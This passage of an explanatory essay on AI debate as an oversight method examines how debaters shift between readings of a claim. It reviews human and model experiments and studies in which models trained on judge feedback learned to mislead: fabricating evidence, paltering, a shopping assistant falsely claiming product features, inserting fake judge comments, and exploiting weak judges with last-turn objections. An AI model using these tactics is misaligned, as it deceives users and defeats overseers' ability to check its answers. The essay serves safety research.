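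Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ice weighs 900 kilograms, so it has to displace 900 litres of water to float. At first, 600 litres of the space below the waterline is ice and 300 litres is air. Then the bubble opens and water replaces the air, so the ice sinks until 900 litres of it are below the waterline.

| Reading of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | "Its displacement increases" | "If its displacement increases, the water spills over" |
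|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice only | 600 litres | 900 litres | True | False |
| The ice and the air | 900 litres | 900 litres | False | True |

The water level depends on the combined displacement of ice and air, which doesn't change, so nothing spills. But the honest debater has to choose which step to attack:

- **The displacement doesn't increase.** The dishonest debater replies that "the iceberg" means the ice, and more of the ice is now under water. This is true.
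- **An increase wouldn't make the water spill.** The dishonest debater replies that "the iceberg" means the whole object, including the bubble. If the whole object displaces more water and the bath is already full, some water must go over the edge. This is true as well.

Whichever step the honest debater attacks, the next round is about a statement that the dishonest debater can defend.

The honest debater can try to point out the switch. Barnes and colleagues suggest saying, roughly, that the other side earlier needed the total amount of displaced water to increase, but is now defending an increase for the ice alone. This answer is correct, but to follow it the judge has to recall a claim from an earlier round, understand that the ice alone and the ice with its air displace different amounts, and work out which amount affects the bath. The dishonest debater only asks the judge to picture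 a block of ice sinking. The suggested sentence is also about 220 characters long, which leaves almost no room for an explanation under the 250-character limit. The team found that such replies might work sometimes but didn't work reliably. They considered volume and displacement relatively easy concepts and expected worse trouble with harder ones.

Other terms besides "the iceberg" are unclear. The displacement "due to" the ice could mean the space the ice takes up below the waterline, which is 600 litres at the start of the invented example, or all the water displaced because of the ice's weight, which is 900 litres because that weight also holds the air under. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force pressing down on the water, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air supports the iceberg a little. The iceberg also displaces some air. Any of these distinctions could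 decide whether a statement about the iceberg's displacement is true.

People can confuse these readings without any intention to deceive. On the forum, neorich argued that the level in the first bath should fall, because the air in the bubble has weight, displaces a little water and then floats away. Other users replied that air has no effect if it is as dense as the air around it. The bubble's air does have weight in the sense of mass times gravity, but the surrounding air would support an equal volume of air, so the bubble adds no downward force. Settling this took several posts and a digression about drilling holes in the ice.

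### Why judges can't just penalise ambiguity

If judges ruled against anyone who made an ambiguous claim, they would often punish the honest debater, because an honest debater who has 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept will be ambiguous too. The dishonest debater could also spend the debate complaining about loose wording, as with "the density varying".

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater should lose if there was compelling evidence that they had lied or misled. An ambiguous sentence isn't compelling evidence, because an honest person could have written it. Hearing both defences of the iceberg argument, one after the other, would expose the dishonest debater, but recursion follows only one objection, so the judge normally hears only one defence. Barnes similarly told Filan that someone who sees a phrase in one context can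 easily settle on a reading without realising that it conflicts with another context they haven't seen.

Asking for clarification works when the ambiguity is small. If "the iceberg" had only two readings, the honest debater could ask which one the dishonest debater meant, then attack the step that is false under that reading. The honest debater has to ask before revealing which step they will attack, because otherwise the dishonest debater can give whichever answer protects that step.

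Clarification also uses up some of the text the judge has time to read. Barnes and colleagues take about 740 characters to list the readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg", which is nearly three times the limit for a debater's whole argument. Definitions can be ambiguous as well. A debater who explains displacement in terms of weight then has to explain weight, and the argument will contain other concepts that need defining. If a concept takes more text to define than the judge can read, at least two readings will remain possible after any clarification that fits into the debate, and the dishonest debater needs only two.

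A longer time limit would help with the iceberg, but the purpose of debate is to settle questions too big for a judge to examine directly. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a computation so long that the judge can't read even one intermediate state. A debater defending a false result can only summarise the state at the halfway point, and many precise states fit the summary. Some follow from the starting point and others lead to the false result. There may be no state that does both, but the honest debater can't work out which half of the computation to challenge, because the other side hasn't committed to a particular state.

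The team tried to remedy this by letting debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent. Barnes told Filan that the team thought changing the rules had fixed the ambiguity problem.

### Limits of the evidence

In the same interview, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work, and described it as fiddling with the rules to see what happened when people played strategically. The team relied mostly on internal trials, with help from contractors, and redesigned the rules when debates failed. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides. The team also looked for questions that were "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", so we can't tell from these failures how often ambiguity would decide a typical debate.

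Barnes and colleagues don't report how often the dishonest side won, or how many of its wins depended on equivocation. In free text, a dishonest debater could be ambiguous, change the subject and misinterpret the opponent in one debate, and nobody measured these tactics separately. The iceberg example is direct evidence that a debater shifted between readings and that pointing this out didn't reliably work. The other free-text debates mostly provide evidence of evasion in general.

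Some of the trouble may have come from the judges or the questions. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that online workers often judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team began to accept only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. But careless judging can't explain the failures with motivated judges. The puzzles were sometimes so ambiguous that the debaters weren't sure which answer was correct. The team therefore added a "question-definer", who explained what the original question meant without seeing the debate. This would stop arguments about the puzzle's wording, but not the iceberg argument, which depended on an ambiguity in the debater's own claim.

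Using people in place of AI systems could bias the results in either direction. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that experts in a subject may have little practice at inventing misleading but consistent stories, so an honest debater might beat them but lose to a more experienced liar. An AI would get that practice in training, where it would be rewarded for every win. But the honest debaters were also people, and a more skilful one might have found a short, clear reply to the iceberg argument.

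To test the new rules against tougher opponents, Barnes's August 2020 post *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes planned to start with a few volunteers and expected them to find flaws in the experimental set-up first. If the debate rules withstood this testing, the team would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

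## What experiments with human judges have found

Later experiments with human judges went back to ordinary written debates without recursion and measured how often the judges were right. They mostly tested whether debate works at all, or whether rhetoric can sway a judge. None compared debaters who could shift their claims with debaters who couldn't. The evidence about equivocation therefore comes from details of the experiments, such as the rules that held debaters to what they had said and the kinds of mistakes judges made.

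### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people debates of one or two turns to help them answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The debates didn't significantly improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggests some reasons. The debaters faced at most one rebuttal, so they had little to fear from making a claim they couldn't defend. The judges also had 90 seconds to skim the passage themselves, and may have learned more from that than from the debaters.

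Michael and colleagues changed both conditions. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters, and the judge could read none of it. Each debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and its two possible answers, and gives a probability for each.
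2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, updates the probabilities, and either ends the debate or asks for another round.
4. In each further round, the debaters reply in turn. A turn has at most 750 characters, of which 250 can be quotations from the story.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who asked for two extra rounds and ended 80% sure of an answer scored −0.42 if it was correct and −2.42 if it was wrong. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. Because the judge could always ask for another round, a debater could never count on having the last word. This should discourage claim shifting, since a debater who returns to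 the stronger claim at the end may have to defend it again.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to the consultancies' 4. Debate accuracy fell short of the 90% that OpenAI's team had required, but some of the questions had doubtful answers, and Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect process would have reached only about 92.5%.

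Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges. When it was the consultant, judges were more accurate if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), and debate had no advantage over consultancy. We can't learn much about a tactic as subtle as changing what a word means from debaters who lie this badly. The human debaters were better, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that these debaters may have missed the strongest dishonest strategies or given up too easily.

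Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had stronger language models debate questions about a hidden text. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates again helped human judges substantially.

### What verified quotations hold in place

The software highlighted quotations from the story, so the judge knew they were word for word. A debater could choose a misleading passage but couldn't invent one or reword it later. OpenAI's physics debaters had no shared text to quote when they disagreed about what "the iceberg" displaced.

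Quotations alone don't seem to explain debate's advantage. Consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters compared with 362), but their judges were wrong more often. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent had the chance to refute it and didn't.

Debaters can't change the wording of a verified quotation, but they can still choose what their own claims mean. The garden-spray seller could accurately quote the label's words "approved for sale" and still tell the shopper that the spray is safe. The quotation would help the shopper's friend show that the label doesn't mention dogs, but the friend would still have to explain why this matters, and the shopper would have to follow the explanation. All the debates and consultancies in this experiment allowed quotations, so the results don't show whether quotations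 make evasive wording less effective.

### Why judges got debates wrong

Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of every wrong verdict. Their figures imply that judges reached wrong verdicts in 24 debates and 25 consultancies. A wrong verdict could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
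| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Question depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52% |

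The row about slight differences in meaning comes closest to equivocation, but it covers only two debates. Even in those, the difficulty was in the question, and nothing indicates that a debater switched between two readings of a claim. The list has no category for a dishonest debater who evades an objection. Evasion could have played a part in some of the 38% of cases where the judge missed a clear argument, but that category would cover both judges who were distracted and judges who weren't paying attention.

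Judges also ended some debates early, which a dishonest debater could exploit by shifting claims. In a quarter of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the judge stopped after the opening round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate immediately. If a debater defends the weaker reading of a claim and then returns to the stronger one, a judge who stops at that point never hears the opponent's objection. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

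Under the original 2018 debate proposal, a debater caught lying would lose automatically. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule in their debates because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and they told judges only to work out which answer was correct. Judges still tended to decide strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This occasionally led them to the wrong verdict, for example when the dishonest debater convinced them that the honest one had lied. In at least one debate, the honest debater did lie, thinking it would help.

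A judge who punishes obvious lies gives debaters a reason to avoid them, but a debater who shifts claims may never tell one. Each of the spray seller's statements, for example, is true on some reading. An honest debater can be at greater risk of punishment, because clarifying a loosely worded claim can make them look as if they have been caught changing their story.

Vague questions caused less trouble than they might have because the judge's task was to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. Arguments about an ambiguous question therefore became arguments about what its author probably meant. People who ask an AI system their own questions have no answer key, and what a word like "safe" should mean depends on their circumstances, such as whether they own a dog. Michael and colleagues expect that debaters will need to learn about the judge's situation before committing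 to an answer, and warn that debaters could persuade the judge to accept a framing of the question that goes against the judge's own interests.

### Judges who already have an opinion

When a question was about an unfamiliar story, judges had no reason to favour either answer, and nearly all began close to 50%. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and separated judges with mainstream beliefs from sceptics. Debate also improved human judges' accuracy in this study, but by less than in the later experiment by Carro and colleagues, whose judges started out less accurate.

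Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, judges first said whether they believed such aircraft exist, then chose between two more specific statements. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and concluded that supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable. Judges then read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with the correct general belief.

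| What the judges did | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | n/a |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | n/a |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | n/a |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

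Only the second row shows a statistically significant change in accuracy. Of the 92 judges in that row, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Random guessing can't easily explain that pattern. Because these judges started below 50%, guessing again on a two-way choice would also have moved their accuracy towards 50%, but about seven would have switched to the wrong answer for every ten who switched to the right one.

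Debate helped most among judges who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, though more than half still answered wrongly. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving their accuracy.

In the third row, the final question was about a different statement on the same topic. For example, a judge who had read the debate about the ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether people apply what they learn from a debate to related claims. The result was in that direction but isn't distinguishable from chance. The question matters for claim shifting because a debater who shifts claims relies on the judge to carry support for one claim over to another. In this experiment the inference was reasonable, since both true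 statements depended on supersonic aircraft existing.

### The rule about keeping one stance

To keep debaters to a coherent line of reasoning, Carro and colleagues gave each one a general claim to argue from, such as that humans have developed supersonic aircraft. The debater could never assume the opposing claim or concede. The researchers feared that debaters would drift towards a shared position. This differs from claim shifting, which hides a disagreement, but loose wording makes both possible.

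Nobody has tested whether the rule works. All the debaters and consultants had to follow it, so there are no debates without it for comparison. Without the rule, debate might have improved accuracy just as much, or not at all.

The rule should prevent some retreats. A debater who has to maintain that supersonic aircraft don't exist can't admit under pressure that Concorde, the British-French airliner, carried passengers. But the rule doesn't specify what the general claim means, and the false claim was already hedged. It was that humans haven't developed supersonic aircraft "capable of reliably traveling" at or above the speed of sound.

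An opening round that Carro and colleagues reproduce shows how a debater could use such a hedge. One side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other side wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This could mean that no supersonic airliner ever flew, which would rule out a ban but is false. It could also mean that supersonic airliners never became a practical success, which is easier to defend but doesn't rule out a ban, because governments can ban impractical aircraft. The debater needed the first reading and could have retreated to the second without abandoning the required stance. The two sides wrote this round simultaneously, so the debater wasn't retreating from an objection, and there is no report of how judges understood the sentence.

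Other topics left less room for this. For example, whether a particular supercomputer was the first to perform a billion billion calculations per second is mostly a matter of record. An experiment with many such questions may underestimate how much trouble ambiguity causes on questions about what is safe, fair or effective.

### Panels of judges

Several judges might catch a change of meaning that one judge would miss. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 judges they had already recruited into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority in each group was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant. Individually, the same judges gained about 13 percentage points, so most of the groups' 19-point gain came from the debate and the rest from voting.

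Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges tend to do. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.6 this is about 0.65, so voting reduces scattered mistakes. But if a shifted claim fooled 60% of judges, p would be 0.4, and the claim would fool about 65% of panels. Weighting votes by confidence has a similar weakness, because a judge who accepts each step of the spray argument on its most favourable reading will be confident as well as wrong.

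In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of two to four people discussed a debate online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy hardly changed, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion could reveal an equivocation if, for example, one judge mentioned having taken "safe" to mean legal and another replied that they took it to mean harmless. Carro and colleagues don't report whether any group discovered that its members had understood a claim differently.

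They also ran panels made up only of AI judges. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Forcing the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges built from different models from 58% to 64%, but those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models. Copies of one model are also likely to read an ambiguous sentence the same way, and then none of them would have a reason to point out the ambiguity.

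### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

The detective debates of Liu and colleagues, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, tested persuasion more directly. Language models wrote them about four short stories, and the judge read only the debate. Each story had an ordinary version and 16 manipulated ones, in which one side used one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** treating an opening fact as the standard against which to measure everything else.
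- **Jargon:** describing ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language.
- **Length:** adding a further reason and more supporting detail.
- **Fallacies:** building the argument around one of seven kinds of bad reasoning.

To make a manipulated version, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's turns unchanged. This isolates the effect of the wording, but the opponent never responds to the new wording. In a live debate, an opponent could point out that the jargon adds nothing or that the reasoning is faulty. The experiment therefore measures how rhetoric affects a judge without the opponent's response, which is the part of debate that is supposed to help.

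The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. Six AI models judged each manipulated version, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they had it rewritten. The results therefore don't show what happens when a debater tries one of these techniques at random. They may better reflect what happens in training, where a debater also keeps whatever works on its judge, though training would involve far more attempts.

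A separate quality check probably made claim shifting less likely to appear in the collection. An AI model scored both sides of every debate, and each side needed at least 27 points out of 30. The criteria included engaging directly with the opponent and not being evasive, so a debater who noticeably dodged a challenge could have failed. The collection therefore isn't a good place to look for the tactics that OpenAI's dishonest debaters used.

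Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a technique, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The reported effect is half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In ordinary debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker used a technique. Only 72 people read an ordinary debate, so this difference may be chance. The experiment gives firm evidence that verdicts depended on which side used the technique, but it is less clear how much using a technique helps compared with plain argument.

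The separate effects were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant by itself. The interval for fallacies runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so planted fallacies may have had no effect or a large one.

Of the seven fallacies, moral equivalence is the closest to equivocation. It describes a minor fault and a serious one in the same way. The researchers' example is a lawyer who says that filing evidence late is no different from destroying it, because both keep the truth from the jury. That phrase covers both a delay and a permanent loss. Straw-manning also replaces one claim with another, but the claim it replaces is the opponent's. Neither fallacy has a separate result, so even this indirect evidence about changes of meaning is missing.

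### Whether judges notice

People were bad at recognising the techniques. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Of the 76 people who read a debate with planted fallacies, 18 correctly named the side that used them and six picked the matching description.

Judges who identified the manipulated side were less likely than other judges to have voted for it (48% compared with 63%). Noticing a trick may protect people from it. Alternatively, people may describe whichever side they rejected as the biased one, since Liu and colleagues asked judges to identify the manipulated side after the verdict. Those who identified it were no more accurate than the others.

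Judges who said they were familiar with the technique followed the manipulated side just as often as other judges. Teaching people the term "motte-and-bailey" may therefore not be enough to protect them from the tactic, although this experiment can't establish that.

A few judges explained their verdict by pointing to an inconsistency, such as a contradiction in someone's testimony. Only two of the eight who did so in a manipulated debate sided with the manipulator, compared with 63% of other judges who gave reasons. This is relevant here because noticing a shifted claim also requires comparing two statements. But eight is a very small sample, and all eight had read the same story, the easiest of the four.

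Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But each story kept the same order in all its versions, with the accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which the accuser went first may just have been easier to solve.

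### Reconciling the two 2026 studies

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs, while Liu and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases compromise debate. Both can be right, since a debate can teach judges something and still leave them open to rhetoric. The first study measured whether people knew more after reading a debate than before, and the second measured whether a change in style affected their verdicts.

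If the dishonest side alone gained 8.6 points in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges' accuracy after the debate would fall from 57.6% to 49.0%. That would remove about half of the improvement over the 41.3% they started with. The debates were too different for this rough calculation to be a forecast.

One difference is how much the ordinary debates helped. Judges in the detective experiment were right only about half the time, no better than chance, even when neither side used a technique. The researchers didn't ask them for a verdict before the debate, so they may still have learned something from it. Their task was hard because the debaters had to interpret a fixed set of clues, and the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the story found most suspicious. A debater arguing about supersonic aircraft could instead bring in a decisive fact, such as the date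 Concorde entered service.

Judges may also be harder to mislead when they can ask questions and the opposing debater can reply. They did best, at 84%, in the experiment where they could ask questions and continue for as long as they wanted. In the science and technology debates, the debaters could answer each other, but judges couldn't question them. In the manipulated detective debates, the opponent never reacted to the manipulation. This ordering fits that explanation, but the experiments also differed in their topics, debaters and judges, so it is only suggestive.

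Studies differ on whether confident judges are more accurate. Among people who had read a debate about science or technology, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all readers. In the detective experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Giving confident judges more weight could therefore make verdicts more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, and someone running a debate on a question without a known answer couldn't tell which effect it would have.

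Neither study estimates how well claim shifting works. Both sides could use the techniques in the detective debates, which moved verdicts towards whoever used them. If both debaters learned to write at length and in jargon, much of the advantage might cancel out. Equivocation would mostly favour the side that is wrong, because a debater has a lot to gain from mixing two readings of an argument that fails on both, but little reason to mix them if the argument holds on one. The shift of 8.6 points could therefore overstate or understate the effect of equivocation.

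## Whether training for persuasion rewards shifting claims

The debaters in those experiments were people, or language models that researchers had asked to argue for one side. A model trained on judges' verdicts could learn to shift its claims without being asked to. Researchers have seen models learn several other ways to win over a judge, and these cases give some idea of when training would reward claim shifting.

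### When a shift earns more reward

In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several responses to the same question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need to understand why a response scored well.

Judges don't have to miss most shifts for training to reinforce shifting. Suppose a debater with a wrong answer wins with probability w if it keeps to one reading throughout. If it shifts, it wins with probability a when the judge misses the shift and b when the judge notices. With m as the probability that the judge misses it, shifting earns more reward when

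m × a + (1 − m) × b > w, which means m > (w − b) / (a − b)

As an invented example, suppose a debater wins 30% of debates by keeping to one reading (w = 0.3), 70% when it shifts and the judge misses the shift (a = 0.7), and 10% when the judge catches it (b = 0.1). Shifting then wins more debates than keeping to one reading if the judge misses more than a third of the shifts. Even a judge who catches 60% of them rewards the tactic, because shifting still wins 34% of debates.

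If correct answers win 80% of the time, a model that can choose its answer and knows the correct one does far better by giving it. Training would then mostly reinforce shifting claims on questions where the model doesn't know the answer, or where judges find the truth hard to believe.

A trick that works on every topic may also be easier to learn than the topics themselves. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set of mathematics problems to a fifth, a model rewarded for correct answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. A model rewarded for convincing a judge showed a smaller gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an AI judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Nearly every subject has ambiguous words, so claim shifting could also carry over from one subject to another.

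### Models that answer to one reader

Ordinary training on human preferences can teach a model to mislead people even when nobody intends to reward that. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave one group of judges three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. They gave another group, students with programming experience, ten minutes to check a program. During training, automatic stand-ins for human judgement supplied the rewards.

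| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, predicted ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, predicted chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

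The models barely improved at the tasks. The last column covers only questions a model got wrong both before and after training, so the later wrong answers were simply more convincing.

Judges' comments helped the researchers work out that, on the passages, the models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, commit subtle causal fallacies, and argue consistently for something untrue. Arguing consistently for an untruth is almost the opposite of shifting claims, because the claim keeps one meaning but is false. The models also had little need to shift, because the judges couldn't question them and they never had to retreat from a claim.

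Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the models in their own study. A detector for equivocation might fail in the same way if its designers tested it only on models they had told to equivocate.

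*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies evasive language directly. Two of its categories are close to claim shifting. Weasel words are vague expressions, such as "many experts say", that let a speaker avoid a firm statement. Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression, as the garden-spray seller does by mentioning legal approval. The paper reports that training on human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Weasel words and paltering both make a later retreat easier, but neither category shows whether the speaker later relies on a stronger reading.

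Some of their most striking figures concern plain falsehoods. An AI shopping assistant answered questions about the cheapest of three products, and training rewarded it for satisfying users immediately. When the assistant had information that the product lacked a feature the user wanted, the share of replies claiming the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When it had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Training made the assistant less truthful, apparently without confusing it about what was true.

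These results suggest that a model has little need for double meanings when nobody challenges it. A seller alone with the shopper can lie and say the spray is harmless to dogs. If a well-informed friend is there too, that lie becomes risky and a true but evasive answer becomes more attractive. Debate training could therefore favour subtler tactics than training on a single model's answers does, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

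Such tactics are also hard to measure. The people who labelled replies for Liang and colleagues agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. An AI labeller matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of the people agreed. Equivocation may be even harder to label, because the labeller has to compare two uses of a word and decide whether the conclusion depends on the difference.

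### What an opponent changed

Kenton and colleagues trained models in debates where a generator solves a mathematics problem and a critic attacks the solution. One model plays both parts from different prompts, so training either side also changes the other. The judge is a smaller model that stays fixed during training and can solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. Both debaters reason in private first. The judge sees only the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct.

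To find out how reliable the judge remained, the researchers compared its verdicts with the known answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejected. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepted, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0, regardless of how many solutions are correct. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling score during training as judge hacking.

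The score fell steadily without a critic. Adding one made the score hold up for much longer and kept the generator from losing its peak accuracy as training went on. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures, or roughly two percentage points. The researchers care more about the stability, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The 77.3% comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

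The hacking that debate prevented was crude. Without an opponent, the generator learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With an opponent, the generator didn't learn to fake comments, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

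The critic developed two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, as a critic should. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These quibbles were the closest thing to equivocation in the experiment, but the ambiguity was in the problem, not in the critic's own claims. They resemble the complaint about "the density varying" in OpenAI's iceberg debate.

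Quibbling rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but it sometimes won a few, which can be enough for training to favour it. If a critic gets no votes for admitting that a solution is correct and one vote in eight for quibbling, the rewards are 0 and 0.125. This may be why the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It ended up behaving the same way with the standard prompt, which was to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, as with a prompt to argue against every solution.

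In one objection, the critic falsely accused the generator of contradicting itself. The problem asked when three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The generator used a standard equation, noted that the case where the first term is zero needed separate treatment, and checked that case correctly. The critic claimed that it had contradicted its own logic by applying the equation everywhere. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the charge. This was possible because the equation meant the same thing each time, but algebra can't settle whether someone has changed the meaning of "safe".

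### Word limits and room for definitions

These results depended on keeping the critic brief. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. They think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players in some such way.

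A length limit that stops padding also leaves less room to explain what a word means. Barnes and colleagues needed about 740 characters, or roughly 120 words, to list the readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg". That list wouldn't fit in a 100-word critique, and in a 150-word critique it would leave about 30 words to show which reading the argument depended on and where the meaning changed. The limit didn't apply to the generator's solution, so a generator could use a term loosely throughout a long solution and leave the critic a few sentences to explain the ambiguity.

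Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short critique may leave out nuance that would help the judge. Their runs with different length limits reached similar accuracy, which suggests that extra length made little difference on these problems. But mathematical terms usually have settled definitions. Debaters arguing about what is safe or fair may have to agree on what those words mean before they can say anything useful, so the same limit could reduce accuracy much more.

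Relaxing the length limit may not solve the problem, because a dishonest debater could use the extra space for definitions that look careful but still leave two readings open. A judge who favours length would also reward this.

### Objections the judge doesn't check

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, even though the generator used part of its reply to make accusations and write in capital letters. A judge who doesn't check whether a quotation is real is unlikely to notice when the meaning of a real one has shifted.

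In a similar experiment by another team, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the generator's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In a four-turn version, the critic would first agree that a solution appeared correct, then condemn it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. This comes closer to claim shifting than anything in Kenton and colleagues' debates. The critic reversed itself openly, without using any double meaning, and a weak judge still didn't hold it to its earlier agreement. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had almost mastered this team's easier problems before training, and that the team had restricted how much the model could reason.

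Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models, but they examined why some judges gained nothing from a critic. They reviewed verdicts that turned out to be correct and counted how often the judge had verified the solution itself. The three judges that benefited from debate had done so in at least 91% of the full debates reviewed. The other two often just summarised the critique. One verified the solution 82% of the time in consultancy but 31% in debate, and the other 67% in consultancy and 53% in debate.

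*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a program that gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The critic correctly pointed this out, and the judge could have confirmed it by checking the code. Instead, the judge drew up a table of checks whose row for zero relied on a special case that the program didn't contain, and it confidently rejected the objection.

In an updated version of the post, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly) for the stronger pair of Qwen models was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, although the gap may partly reflect that critics tend to make mistakes on harder questions. Training a critic with such a judge would do little to encourage accuracy, since a confident false objection would often receive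 as much reward as a true one.

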